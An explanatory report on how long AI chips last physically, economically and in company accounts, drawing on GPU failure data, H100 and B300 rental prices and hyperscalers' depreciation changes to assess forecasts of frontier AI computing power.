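# Chip Lifetimes, Depreciation and Forecasts of Frontier AI Computing Power

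## What is depreciation, and why would it affect how much computing power AI developers have?

AI developers train and run their models on specialised processors called AI chips. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest developers each use hundreds of thousands of them. People disagree about how long a chip stays useful, with estimates ranging from two or three years to six or more. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because the number of chips in use limits how much research a developer can do and how large a model it can train.

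Much of the public argument has been about depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading the cost of a long-lived asset over the years a company uses it. Because depreciation is bookkeeping, a change in it can affect computing power only indirectly, through the decisions people make after reading the accounts.

### Spreading the cost of a chip

When a company pays an electricity bill, it counts the whole bill as an expense, which reduces its profit by that amount. A chip will be used for years, so accountants treat its purchase as capital expenditure (capex), which is cash spent on long-lived assets. Paying for the chip reduces the company's cash immediately but not its profit, because the company has exchanged one asset (cash) for another (the chip). The company then counts part of the chip's cost as an expense each year, which is called depreciation. The part of the cost not yet charged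 is the chip's book value.

Large cloud companies generally use the straight-line method, which makes every slice the same size:

yearly depreciation = (cost − residual value) ÷ accounting life

The accounting life is the number of years over which the company depreciates the chip; company filings call it the "useful life". Residual value is roughly what the company expects to get for the chip when it has finished with it. The exact definition, in the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment*, is the amount the company would get for the asset today, after selling costs, if the asset were already as old and worn as it will be at the end of its use. (The IASB, or International Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for companies in most countries outside the United States. American companies follow a separate set, US GAAP, which works in much the same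 way here.)

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a chip that costs $40,000 and has no residual value. Depreciation is $10,000 a year if spread over four years and $5,000 a year if spread over eight. To see the effect on profit, suppose the chip earns $12,000 a year, after running costs, for eight years.

| | Four-year accounting life | Eight-year accounting life |
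|---|---|---|
| Cash paid at purchase | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Depreciation in each of years 1–4 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Depreciation in each of years 5–8 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Profit in each of years 1–4 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Profit in each of years 5–8 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Total profit over eight years | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Book value after four years | $0 | $20,000 |

The longer life more than triples early profit, but the total over eight years is the same and, as Rajgopal puts it, "nothing real has changed". This effect on early profit is why companies' depreciation schedules have drawn attention. The investor Michael Burry says the schedules will understate the depreciation of the largest technology companies by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

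Residual value can greatly reduce the difference in yearly expense between two depreciation schedules. Suppose one company plans to sell its $40,000 chip after four years for $16,000, while another plans to run the same chip for eight years until it is worthless. The first company records $6,000 of depreciation a year and the second records $5,000. In response to critics who compare only accounting lives, *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) argues that different lives may reflect different plans, and that yearly expenses may differ less than the lives suggest.

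The industry uses straight-line depreciation by convention. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) notes that US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including ones that charge more in the early years, which might fit an asset whose resale value drops steeply at first. The article also notes that depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, and that the large cloud companies hold more than $100 billion of unfinished projects that they have not begun to depreciate. With spending growing quickly, this delay means their current depreciation mostly reflects chips and buildings from earlier, smaller rounds of spending.

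### When the estimate changes

The accounting life is a forecast, and managers revise it. International rules require a review at least once a year. US rules contain no such explicit requirement for physical assets, though PwC, the accounting firm, advises companies to reassess whenever events suggest that the figure is wrong. Under both sets of rules, a revision changes reported profits only for the current and later years.

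A company that depreciates the $40,000 chip over eight years charges $5,000 a year, so after two years the book value is $30,000. If managers then decide that the chip will last only four years in all, they must charge the remaining $30,000 over two years, and the yearly charge jumps to $15,000. Had they chosen four years at the start, the charge would have been $10,000 every year. An optimistic estimate of a chip's life therefore raises reported profit in the early years and lowers it in later ones.

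In its annual report for 2025, Amazon (2026) says that it lengthened the estimated life of its servers from five to six years at the start of 2024, then cut it back to five for some servers and networking equipment at the start of 2025 because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. The cut raised its 2025 depreciation and amortisation expense by $1.4 billion and lowered net income by $1.0 billion, a little over 1% of the $77.7 billion it earned that year. Separately, according to Cooper, Amazon took about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

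A write-down is a sudden, one-off cut in an asset's book value, made when the company no longer expects to earn that value back. Under the US test, as PwC describes it, the company first adds up the cash it expects from using and finally selling the asset, with no discount for having to wait for the money. It writes the asset down only if this total is less than the book value, in which case it cuts the book value to fair value, meaning what a buyer would pay now.

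This means a small change in an owner's forecast can trigger a large loss. Suppose the chip with a book value of $30,000 would sell for $15,000, and its owner expects it to bring in $32,000 over its remaining six years. The owner writes down nothing. If the forecast falls to $28,000, the chip fails the test and the owner books a loss of $15,000. International rules discount the future cash, so they require write-downs sooner. At a 10% discount rate, $32,000 spread evenly over six years is worth about $23,000 today, and the owner would already have to write off about $7,000. In practice, Rajgopal adds, companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so some chips that would fail it alone can avoid a write-down if they are in a profitable data centre.

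### Three lives of one chip

A chip's "life" can mean three different lengths of time, and people often confuse them. The physical life is how long the chip works before it fails beyond repair. The economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to keep running, counting the value of the power and space it takes up. The accounting life is the period over which the company depreciates the chip in its books.

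Suppose a company buys a chip for $40,000 and records $8,000 of depreciation a year over an accounting life of five years. The chip would run for nine years before it broke. It earns $20,000 in its first year, and its income then falls by 30% a year as better chips become available. Electricity, cooling and upkeep cost $3,000 a year. In year six the chip has a book value of zero but still earns about $3,400, so the company keeps it on. In year seven it would earn about $2,350, less than its running costs, so the company switches it off even though it still works. Its physical life is nine years, its economic life six and its accounting life five.

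Now suppose that the data centre has no spare electricity, and that a newer chip could use the old one's share of the power to earn an extra $3,000 a year. Including those lost earnings, keeping the old chip costs $6,000 a year. It would earn only about $4,800 in year five, so the company removes it after four years, with $8,000 still on the books. Scarce power has shortened the chip's economic life by two years without changing its accounting life. The company may sell the chip to someone with spare power, in which case it still adds to the world's computing power.

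Under the IASB rules, the accounting life is the period over which a particular company expects to have the asset available for use, given wear, obsolescence and legal limits such as the end of a lease. It isn't meant to match either of the other lives, and it may be shorter than the economic life. PwC gives the example of a company that expects to use a machine for only one more year, though the machine has six years of economic life left. The company depreciates the machine over that one year, down to the price it expects to sell it for. Two companies can therefore correctly report different accounting lives for identical chips.

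### Measuring computing power

Forecasts of computing power deal in quantities of hardware. The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in operation at a given time. Compute additions are the computing power of the chips newly bought in a given period. The two fit together simply:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + additions − retirements

Chips differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them would mislead. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures them in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives its rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that developers now widely use to train and run models. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its rated 8-bit speed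 divided by the H100's. Google's own seventh-generation TPU chip is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The measure uses rated speed, which chips often fall short of in real use. The database also counts chips when they are delivered, roughly one to six months before they are installed, so a total based on sales slightly overstates the number of chips in operation. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up only a small part of the total.

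### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud services and data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share of the world's AI computing power above 70%. All of them except Meta run major cloud businesses that rent computing power to other companies. Neoclouds are younger, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, which they usually buy with borrowed money. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the largest neocloud, followed by companies such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

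Frontier developers train the most capable AI models. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous fleets of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent company and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), "own very little of the hardware they use". OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

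Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The balance between buying and leasing may shift, since the filing also contains plans for the company's own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). For now, the chips behind two of the leading developers are on other companies' books. Those companies choose the accounting lives, raise the money and bear the loss if a chip ages faster than they planned.

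### How a chip's life reaches the compute stock

Chip lifetimes can affect the amount of computing power in two ways. First, if chips stop being worth running after three years instead of six, companies retire them sooner. Second, a company that must replace its chips more often, or that finds it harder to raise funds, can afford fewer additional ones.

The physical and economic life of chips affects how much a company must spend to maintain its computing power. A company with a million chips at $40,000 each that last eight years has to replace 125,000 a year, at a cost of $5 billion. If they last four years, it has to replace 250,000 a year, at a cost of $10 billion. The cost is lower when newer chips deliver the same computing power for less money. Investors call this spending maintenance capex. It depends on how long chips actually last, and Rajgopal warns that it can exceed the depreciation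 in the company's accounts.

The accounting life has no such direct effect on the stock of chips. A company that shortens it from six years to four spends no cash and removes no chips. Its tax bill does not change either, at least in the United States, because tax depreciation follows a separate schedule. In the *Income Taxes* note to its accounts, Amazon reports that a 2025 law restored the option to deduct 100% of the cost of qualifying equipment and significantly reduced the cash Amazon paid in tax. A company can immediately deduct the full cost of a chip for tax and still spread that cost over five or six years in the profit it reports to shareholders.

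So a change in accounting life can affect computing power only by changing what investors, lenders and managers decide. Investors who see lower profits may mark down the shares, which makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new ones. Lenders who conclude that chips lose their value sooner may lend less against each one or ask for faster repayment. Managers may cut their orders to protect next year's earnings. None of these reactions is certain. Investors can read the capex figure in the same accounts, and if they had already assumed a four-year life, they learn nothing new from the revision. A hyperscaler that buys chips out of its own profits can also ignore lenders' doubts, unlike a neocloud that depends on debt.

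Forecasters can also easily mistake the effects of technological change for the effects of an accounting change. Amazon shortened its accounting lives because it judged that AI hardware was improving faster. Faster improvement makes old chips obsolete sooner, but it also means that each dollar spent on new chips buys more computing power. When a company shortens its accounting lives, forecasters should therefore ask what its managers learned about their chips, since that information can affect the compute stock even if no investor or lender reacts to the new schedule.

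## How long do AI chips last, and how long are they worth running?

Managers choosing an accounting life for AI chips can consider failure rates and rental prices, which suggest very different lifespans. Most of the chips in the longest public failure record had no serious fault in about six years of service, while the rental price of Nvidia's H100 fell by almost half in under three years and then partly recovered.

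### How often chips break

The longest public record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to the summer of 2019. Titan held 18,688 GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that Nvidia adapted for AI). Ostrouchov and colleagues published about six years of its failure data in 2020, and statisticians have since reanalysed it. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that either a memory error involving two flipped bits or a loss of contact with the server's main processor could lead the operators to replace a GPU.

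*SSH-Net* (2026) counts 19,319 GPUs in the cleaned data. The first fault was a memory error for 3,093 of them and a lost connection for another 1,127, so about 22% had a serious fault before their records ended. Averaged over 18,688 positions and six years, the rate was slightly less than 4% a year.

That average covers a good deal of variation, even within one machine. Titan's cabinets had a temperature gradient from bottom to top, and the GPUs in the top cages failed sooner than those in the bottom ones. The operators also installed GPUs in an old and a new batch, which differed so much that *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses only the old batch to avoid large biases.

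Titan's GPUs drew at most 235 watts each, while an H100 can draw 700. Since heat shortened GPU lives in Titan, newer chips might wear out faster, and large training runs seem at first to confirm this. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Roughly half came from the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, the number of GPU and memory interruptions in a year would equal about 9% of the number of GPUs.

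This 9% is a rate of interruptions, which is much higher than the rate at which chips need replacing. Thousands of GPUs work in lockstep in such a training run, so a single stalled GPU stops all of them until engineers restart the job from its last saved state. The stalled GPU may need only a reset. It may also stall more than once and be counted each time, but it leaves the compute stock only when its owner retires it.

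*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days in Delta, a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The cluster's 848 Nvidia Ampere GPUs (A40s and A100s) had 63,253 errors, an average of about 32 per GPU per year. Memory errors that the chip failed to contain made up 61% of the total. Four GPUs produced all of those memory errors, and one of the four produced 99% of them.

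Replacements were far rarer. Six GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors and four had failed memory repairs, mostly while the operators were still testing the machine. Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced these GPUs. Even if the two groups don't overlap, that is ten of 848 GPUs in 855 days, or about 0.5% a year. The total would be higher if staff also replaced cards for other faults. Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, so a frontier developer should expect more wear.

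| Machine | What the figure counts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, 18,688 GPUs, six years | First serious fault on each GPU | Just under 4% of GPUs |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Interruptions that came from GPUs or their memory | About 9 per 100 GPUs |
| Delta, 848 Ampere GPUs, 855 days | All logged errors | About 3,200 per 100 GPUs |
| Delta, same GPUs | Likely replacements after memory faults | At most 0.5% of GPUs |

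Unreliable chips reduce the useful work a developer gets from its compute stock much more than they shrink the stock, because errors can interrupt jobs even when every chip survives. On Delta, one type of error forced staff to empty the server of jobs and reboot it, which in one case took 23 hours. Each server was available about 99.5% of the time. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than its calculations require, to cover for those that are out of action.

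A widely circulated claim puts the physical life of data-centre GPUs much lower, at one to two years under normal AI workloads and three at most. Tom's Hardware reported the claim, attributed to an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, but could not verify the person's name. The Titan and Delta data do not support such a short lifespan, and neither does the rental market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes customers renewing contracts on H100s they had already rented for two or three years, some for another four years. Customers would be unlikely to sign such contracts if most of the chips were about to fail.

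### When cloud companies switched off older chips

Microsoft's Azure cloud rented out three older Nvidia chips for years: the K80 for about seven, the P100 for about six and the V100 for about seven and a half. It began offering each chip a year or two after launch. According to Microsoft's retirement notices, Azure withdrew the K80 and P100 in September 2023 and the V100 in September 2025. Nvidia had launched them in 2014, 2016 and 2017, so they were withdrawn roughly nine, seven and eight years after launch. Google offered K80s until 2024.

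These dates are often cited in support of a six-year accounting life. They show that the hardware can last that long, but they are weaker evidence of how long a typical chip earns money. A cloud service's closing date is when its last machines stop, and the company may have removed many others earlier. It may also keep a few old machines, whatever the return, for customers who don't want to rewrite their software. And for much of the time these three chips were in service, AI developers bought far fewer chips than they do now and data centres had spare power.

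### The keep-or-replace test

The price an owner originally paid for a chip does not matter when deciding whether to keep it, because switching the chip off won't bring the money back. With power and space to spare, the test is simple:

keep if rental income > power + space + staff and repairs

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and network, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If space, cooling, staff and repairs cost another 50 cents, the owner keeps about $2.35 of every hour's rent, or $20,600 a year for a chip that is always rented. The rent would easily cover running costs even if they were twice as high. With the assumed costs, it could fall by 80% before the owner should switch the chip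 off.

When power is scarce, the owner has to compare old chips with new ones per megawatt:

keep if old chips' income per megawatt > new chips' income per megawatt − yearly cost of buying the new chips

A megawatt can power about 700 H100s. SemiAnalysis' figures for the latest Nvidia systems imply about 480 chips per megawatt for the GB300, which uses the same GPU as the B300. The comparison leaves out running costs because they are similar for a megawatt of either chip. The table assumes that customers rent every chip all year. The A100's price comes from a single provider's price list for 8 October, as given in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026).

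| Chip | Year launched | Rent per hour | Chips per megawatt | Income per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $1.35 | about 1,100 | $13 million |
| H100 | 2022 | $2.95 | about 700 | $18 million |
| B300 | 2025 | $10.85 | about 480 | $46 million |

However, the owner has to buy the new chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion per gigawatt to build, or $50 million per megawatt. Repaid over five years at 10% interest, this comes to about $13 million a year. After that, the B300s would leave $33 million a year, compared with $18 million for the H100s, so the owner should replace the H100s even though they are still profitable to run. Huang's figure includes the building, so an owner who already has one would gain even more by replacing them.

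The result depends on the rents that new chips can command. If the H100's rent stays the same, replacement stops paying once the B300 rents for less than about $7.40 an hour. Long contracts already pay less than that. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt per year, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. At the top of the five-year range, new chips would leave their owner about $5.5 million a year after the cost of buying them. Old chips also rent for less per hour on long contracts. Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, puts the five-year rent of an H100 at about 60% of its one-month rent, which would give roughly $11 million per megawatt. On those terms the owner would do better to keep the H100s.

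An owner who expects today's short-term prices to last will therefore replace old chips much sooner than one who signs long contracts. But owners who want to replace their chips may not be able to get new ones. In spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Nvidia's densest Blackwell racks also need liquid cooling, which many older buildings lack, so the owners of those buildings have to pay for a refit or keep the chips they can already cool.

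Over longer periods, technical progress favours replacing old chips, especially for owners who are short of power rather than money. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.4 years, while their launch prices have doubled about every five years and their power use about every fifteen. These rates imply that a new chip does nearly six times as much work per watt as one launched four years earlier, and about four times as much per dollar.

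### What an H100 has rented for

Both tests start from the rental price, which has changed a lot. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing power, has tracked the H100's rental price since 2023. The ranges below come from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and cover the middle half of prices for one-year contracts, which SemiAnalysis thinks show changes in demand most clearly.

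| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the range fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, recovering about half of the loss. Demand had grown faster than supply, mainly because of AI agents that work through long tasks. Soaring memory prices also made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or cancelled their orders. By March 2026 it was almost impossible to rent an H100 for any length of time. According to SemiAnalysis, most observers had expected the fall to continue, because the newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300)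 do the same work for less money.

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two series cover different deals and neither is a one-year contract price, so comparing them with the table above gives only a rough idea of the trend. Still, they suggest that H100 prices kept their gains from the spring. The completed-rental index had risen by 4.6% in the previous month.

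The market for newer chips weakened in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had handed chips back to SpaceX, which cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on spare servers. In the week to 28 November, the B300's price fell by 5.7% while the H100's rose by 2.1%. One week of prices is weak evidence, but the B300 had been renting for more than three times as much as the H100, so it had further to fall once buyers had a choice. If the fall continues, it will reduce the gain from replacing old chips and could lengthen the old chips' economic life where power is scarce, provided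 that H100 rents don't fall too.

Old chips can also lose value relative to new ones while rents rise for both. Tunguz (2026), an investor, tracked the gap in hourly price between the B200 and the older H200. It shrank to $0.28 in November 2025, when a large amount of new supply reached the market, and widened to $1.80 in 2026. Tunguz reads the wider gap as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need new hardware. This is consistent with the second test, in which an H100 that earns more than it did a year ago still has to be retired if a B300's earnings have risen by more.

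The prices that AI companies charge their customers add some doubt about how long high GPU rents can last. These companies sell output by the token, a unit of text about three-quarters of a word long. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. A company that earns less per token and pays more per hour must produce more tokens each hour or make a loss. Better software can raise the output of old chips as well as new ones, but new chips are also faster. If token prices keep falling, the chips that produce the fewest tokens per rented hour should lose customers first.

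### Contract renewals and resale

Renewal prices show what customers will pay for older chips when they are free to leave. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, told investors in November 2025 that a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed two quarters before its contract ended, at a price within 5% of the original. The market price of a one-year contract had fallen sharply by then. SemiAnalysis also heard of H100 contracts being renewed in early 2026 at exactly the rates agreed two or three years earlier.

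These reports are evidence against the idea that a chip is nearly worthless once its first contract ends. But companies have the most reason to publicise cases like these, and CoreWeave's shareholders and lenders have a large stake in whether chips keep their value. A customer with 10,000 connected chips, working software and data already in place may also pay more than the market price to stay, because moving would take weeks. An owner whose customer leaves must find a new one at the going rate, which was about $1.70 in October 2025.

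The price of a used chip shows what buyers will pay for all of its remaining years, but used AI chips have no busy public market. Most sit in large servers, which owners tend to sell privately and which only buyers with enough power and cooling can use. Owners who can renew a contract at a good price also have little reason to sell. Most published figures are asking prices. For instance, Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards listed by dealers at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, which doesn't show what a three-year-old card sells for. Even in the much larger rental market, Spheron found the same chip offered at $2.20 to $12.29 an hour.

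Without good sales data, buyers have to estimate a used chip's value by forecasting its rent. Suppose customers rent an H100 80% of the time, it costs 60 cents an hour to run, it has three years of work left, and a buyer wants a 15% yearly return. At $2.95 an hour, the chip and its share of the server are worth about $35,000. At $1.70, the price in October 2025, they are worth about $15,000. That change in rent took place within about a year, and it more than doubles the value of the same hardware. This is a problem for anyone who lends against chips, and it makes resale values from a good year a poor guide to those in a bad one.

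### Do old chips move on to inference?

Companies that use long accounting lives often argue that chips move from one job to another. A developer trains its models on the newest chips and later uses the same chips for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. The argument has a technical basis, because memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. To produce each token, a chip must read the active parts of the model from its memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory speed has doubled only about every 3.4 years, far more slowly than arithmetic speed, so older chips fall behind more slowly on jobs limited by memory.

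Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, tests the argument with prices. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so the owner of old chips can serve them without a developer's permission. Ornn compared the cost of producing a million tokens on rented chips in constant use. One model, gpt-oss-120b, is sparse and uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. The other, Llama-2-70B, is dense and uses all of them.

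| Chip | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.28 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.16 |

Six years after its launch, the A100 was the cheapest of the three chips on the sparse model. Ornn also found that customers were renting 90% of the listed A100s in September, up from 74% in March, even though providers had listed 13% more of them and the price had risen 20%. Ornn's estimates of future rents put the A100's price on a five-year contract at 80% of its one-month price. The design would be more than eleven years old when that contract ended.

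The result for the sparse model may make the A100 look better than it is. Ornn notes that the figures for the A100 and H100 come from different third-party set-ups, and that its figure for the A100 on the dense model is an estimate. If the A100 rents for about half as much as the H100, as it does on the list that Mills gives, the costs in the table imply that it produced at least as many tokens per hour, although it is the slower chip. Differences in software probably explain part of that high output. Ornn's estimates of future rents are analysts' judgements, not prices at which anyone can trade. The company does not claim that open-weight models caused the rise in demand for A100s.

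The comparison also uses rental prices, which already reflect a chip's age. An A100 can be the cheapest way for a customer to produce tokens because its owner accepts a low rent. This is good evidence that old chips stay in use when there is room for them, but an owner who is short of power still has to consider how much other chips could earn using the same power.

SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 the largest sparse models ran best on the newest systems, in which 72 chips work together as one machine and can hold a model too big for a single server, while some training jobs got the best value from H100s. This is almost the opposite of the usual story, in which old chips move from training to inference. Old chips seem to go to whatever work suits their memory and connections and does not need fast answers. Ornn's examples are long-running agents, large batches of model tests, and reinforcement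 learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Some of this is inference and some is training. An owner who assumes that old chips will always be useful for inference is also assuming that enough inference work will suit them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the best-known prediction that older chips would not hold their value. In March 2025 he said that once Nvidia's new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $1.95 an hour to $1.70 over the next seven months, but a year after his remark it was $2.35 and providers had none left. His remark was badly wrong as a forecast of prices. Huang also sells the new chips, and gains when customers replace old ones early.

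Huang's reasoning was sounder than the remark itself. He was describing a data centre with a fixed supply of power, where every old chip takes the place of a new one that would earn more. The $46 million and $18 million per megawatt in the table above illustrate this. But the H100 would have become worthless only if Nvidia had delivered enough Blackwells to meet all the demand, to sites with the right power and cooling. Nvidia fell far short of that, and customers who could not get the new chip paid more for the old one.

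An H100 bought in 2023 could therefore have a wide range of economic lives. At a site with no spare power, a delivery of B300s on the way and customers who pay short-term prices, its economic life ends in late 2026, after three or four years. In a building with spare power that can't cool the newest racks, the chip is worth running until the rent falls below about 60 cents an hour. If rents fall by about 21% a year, as they did between 2023 and 2025, that will take almost seven more years, and the chip may well break first. If a glut halves rents every year, it will take a little over two more years, for a total of about six. Because economic life depends on demand, the supply of better chips and the power available at each site, any single figure for the whole industry averages very different cases.

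## Are cloud companies depreciating their chips too slowly?

The largest cloud companies depreciate their servers over five or six years, while critics put the economic life of AI hardware at two or three. A chip's economic life depends so much on power and demand that any single accounting life will be too long for some chips and too short for others. The critics are probably right that equal yearly depreciation charges are too low in a chip's first years, but there is much less support for a three-year life across whole fleets.

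### How accounting lives have changed

At the start of the 2020s, companies usually depreciated servers over three or four years, according to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm. The table lists the changes that the main owners of AI chips have made since then. Most of the dates and amounts come from Parker's *The Useful Life Question* and Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which collected them from filings and earnings releases. The CoreWeave entry comes from Sean's *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026), and Meta's two changes in 2022 come from The Stack, a technology news site.

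| Company | Took effect | Accounting life of servers | Effect the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | From 4 to 5 years | $3.6 billion less depreciation in 2022 |
| Amazon | January 2024 | From 5 to 6 years | $3.2 billion less in 2024 |
| Amazon | January 2025 | From 6 to 5 years for some equipment | $1.4 billion more in 2025 |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | From 4 to 6 years | Forecast of $3.7 billion more operating income in the year to June 2023 |
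| Alphabet | January 2023 | From 4 to 6 years | $3.9 billion less in 2023 |
| Meta | Second quarter of 2022 | From 4 to 4.5 years | – |
| Meta | Fourth quarter of 2022 | From 4.5 to 5 years | – |
| Meta | January 2025 | From 5 to 5.5 years for most equipment | $2.9 billion less in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | January 2023 | From 5 to 6 years | $20 million less expense in 2023 |

Oracle depreciates its servers over six years, according to press summaries that Parker cites. All these figures cover ordinary servers as well as AI ones, because no company reports a separate life for its GPUs. Microsoft's latest annual report gives only a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment, as Hudson Labs notes, so outsiders can't tell what life it assumes for AI chips.

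Every change but one lengthened the accounting life and raised profit. The companies gave technical reasons: Microsoft credited software that made its servers more efficient to run, and Amazon cited better hardware, software and data-centre design. Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts, says even the most conservative finance chiefs also felt pressure to follow competitors that had lengthened their schedules. Both explanations may be true. A company may have found that servers it replaced after four years could work for six, and its managers may have been more willing to look for such evidence after a rival's profits rose. But the fleets that managers judged in 2022 and 2023 had far fewer AI chips, so their findings about ordinary servers may not apply to today's fleets.

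### Amazon and Meta in early 2025

Amazon and Meta changed their depreciation schedules in opposite directions and announced it eight days apart. Amazon had just booked about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early. In *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, a note to its 2024 accounts, Amazon said it expected those retirements to reduce operating income by another $0.6 billion in 2025, and the shorter depreciation schedule to reduce it by $0.7 billion. The cost of the shorter schedule grew as Amazon bought more equipment, from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $392 million in the third and roughly $500 million in the fourth. Amazon also lengthened the life of its heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen, which it expected to add $0.9 billion to operating income, more than offsetting the $0.7 billion.

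Meta's six-month extension was worth almost 4% of its expected pre-tax profit for 2025, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). At the end of 2024, Meta had $68.4 billion of servers and network assets at cost. Depreciating them over 5.5 years instead of five would cut the annual expense by only about $1.2 billion, less than half the reduction Meta reported.

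Part of the difference comes from the rule that a company applies a new life only to the remaining book value. Suppose a server has $8,000 left on the books and one year left to run. Adding six months spreads the $8,000 over a year and a half, so the yearly charge falls by a third, to about $5,300. The same extension cuts a brand-new server's charge by only 9%. The oldest equipment therefore produces the biggest savings, but they are short-lived, because the owner still has to charge the rest of the $8,000 the following year.

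Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, considers the split between Amazon and Meta the most telling fact in the debate. Both companies saw the same public evidence about AI hardware and carried out formal studies, and their auditors accepted the results. Parker concludes that managers have room to choose their estimates. Cooper attributes such differences to the companies' plans for their equipment.

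Amazon and Meta use their servers differently, which matters when estimating the servers' useful lives. Amazon rents its servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, while Meta runs its own for advertising and other internal work. Their estimates are also closer than the headlines suggested. Amazon now uses five years for part of its equipment and six for the rest, and Meta uses 5.5 for most of its own. Still, a half-year difference in useful life was worth $2.9 billion to Meta, so a small disagreement between honest estimates can move profits by billions.

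### Microsoft's change in 2026

The latest annual reports that Sean compared in October 2026 show no new changes to the period over which servers are depreciated. In July, however, Microsoft said that it would depreciate data-centre buildings over 25 years instead of 15. Fortune (2026) reported that this cut Microsoft's planned capex for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing its actual spending.

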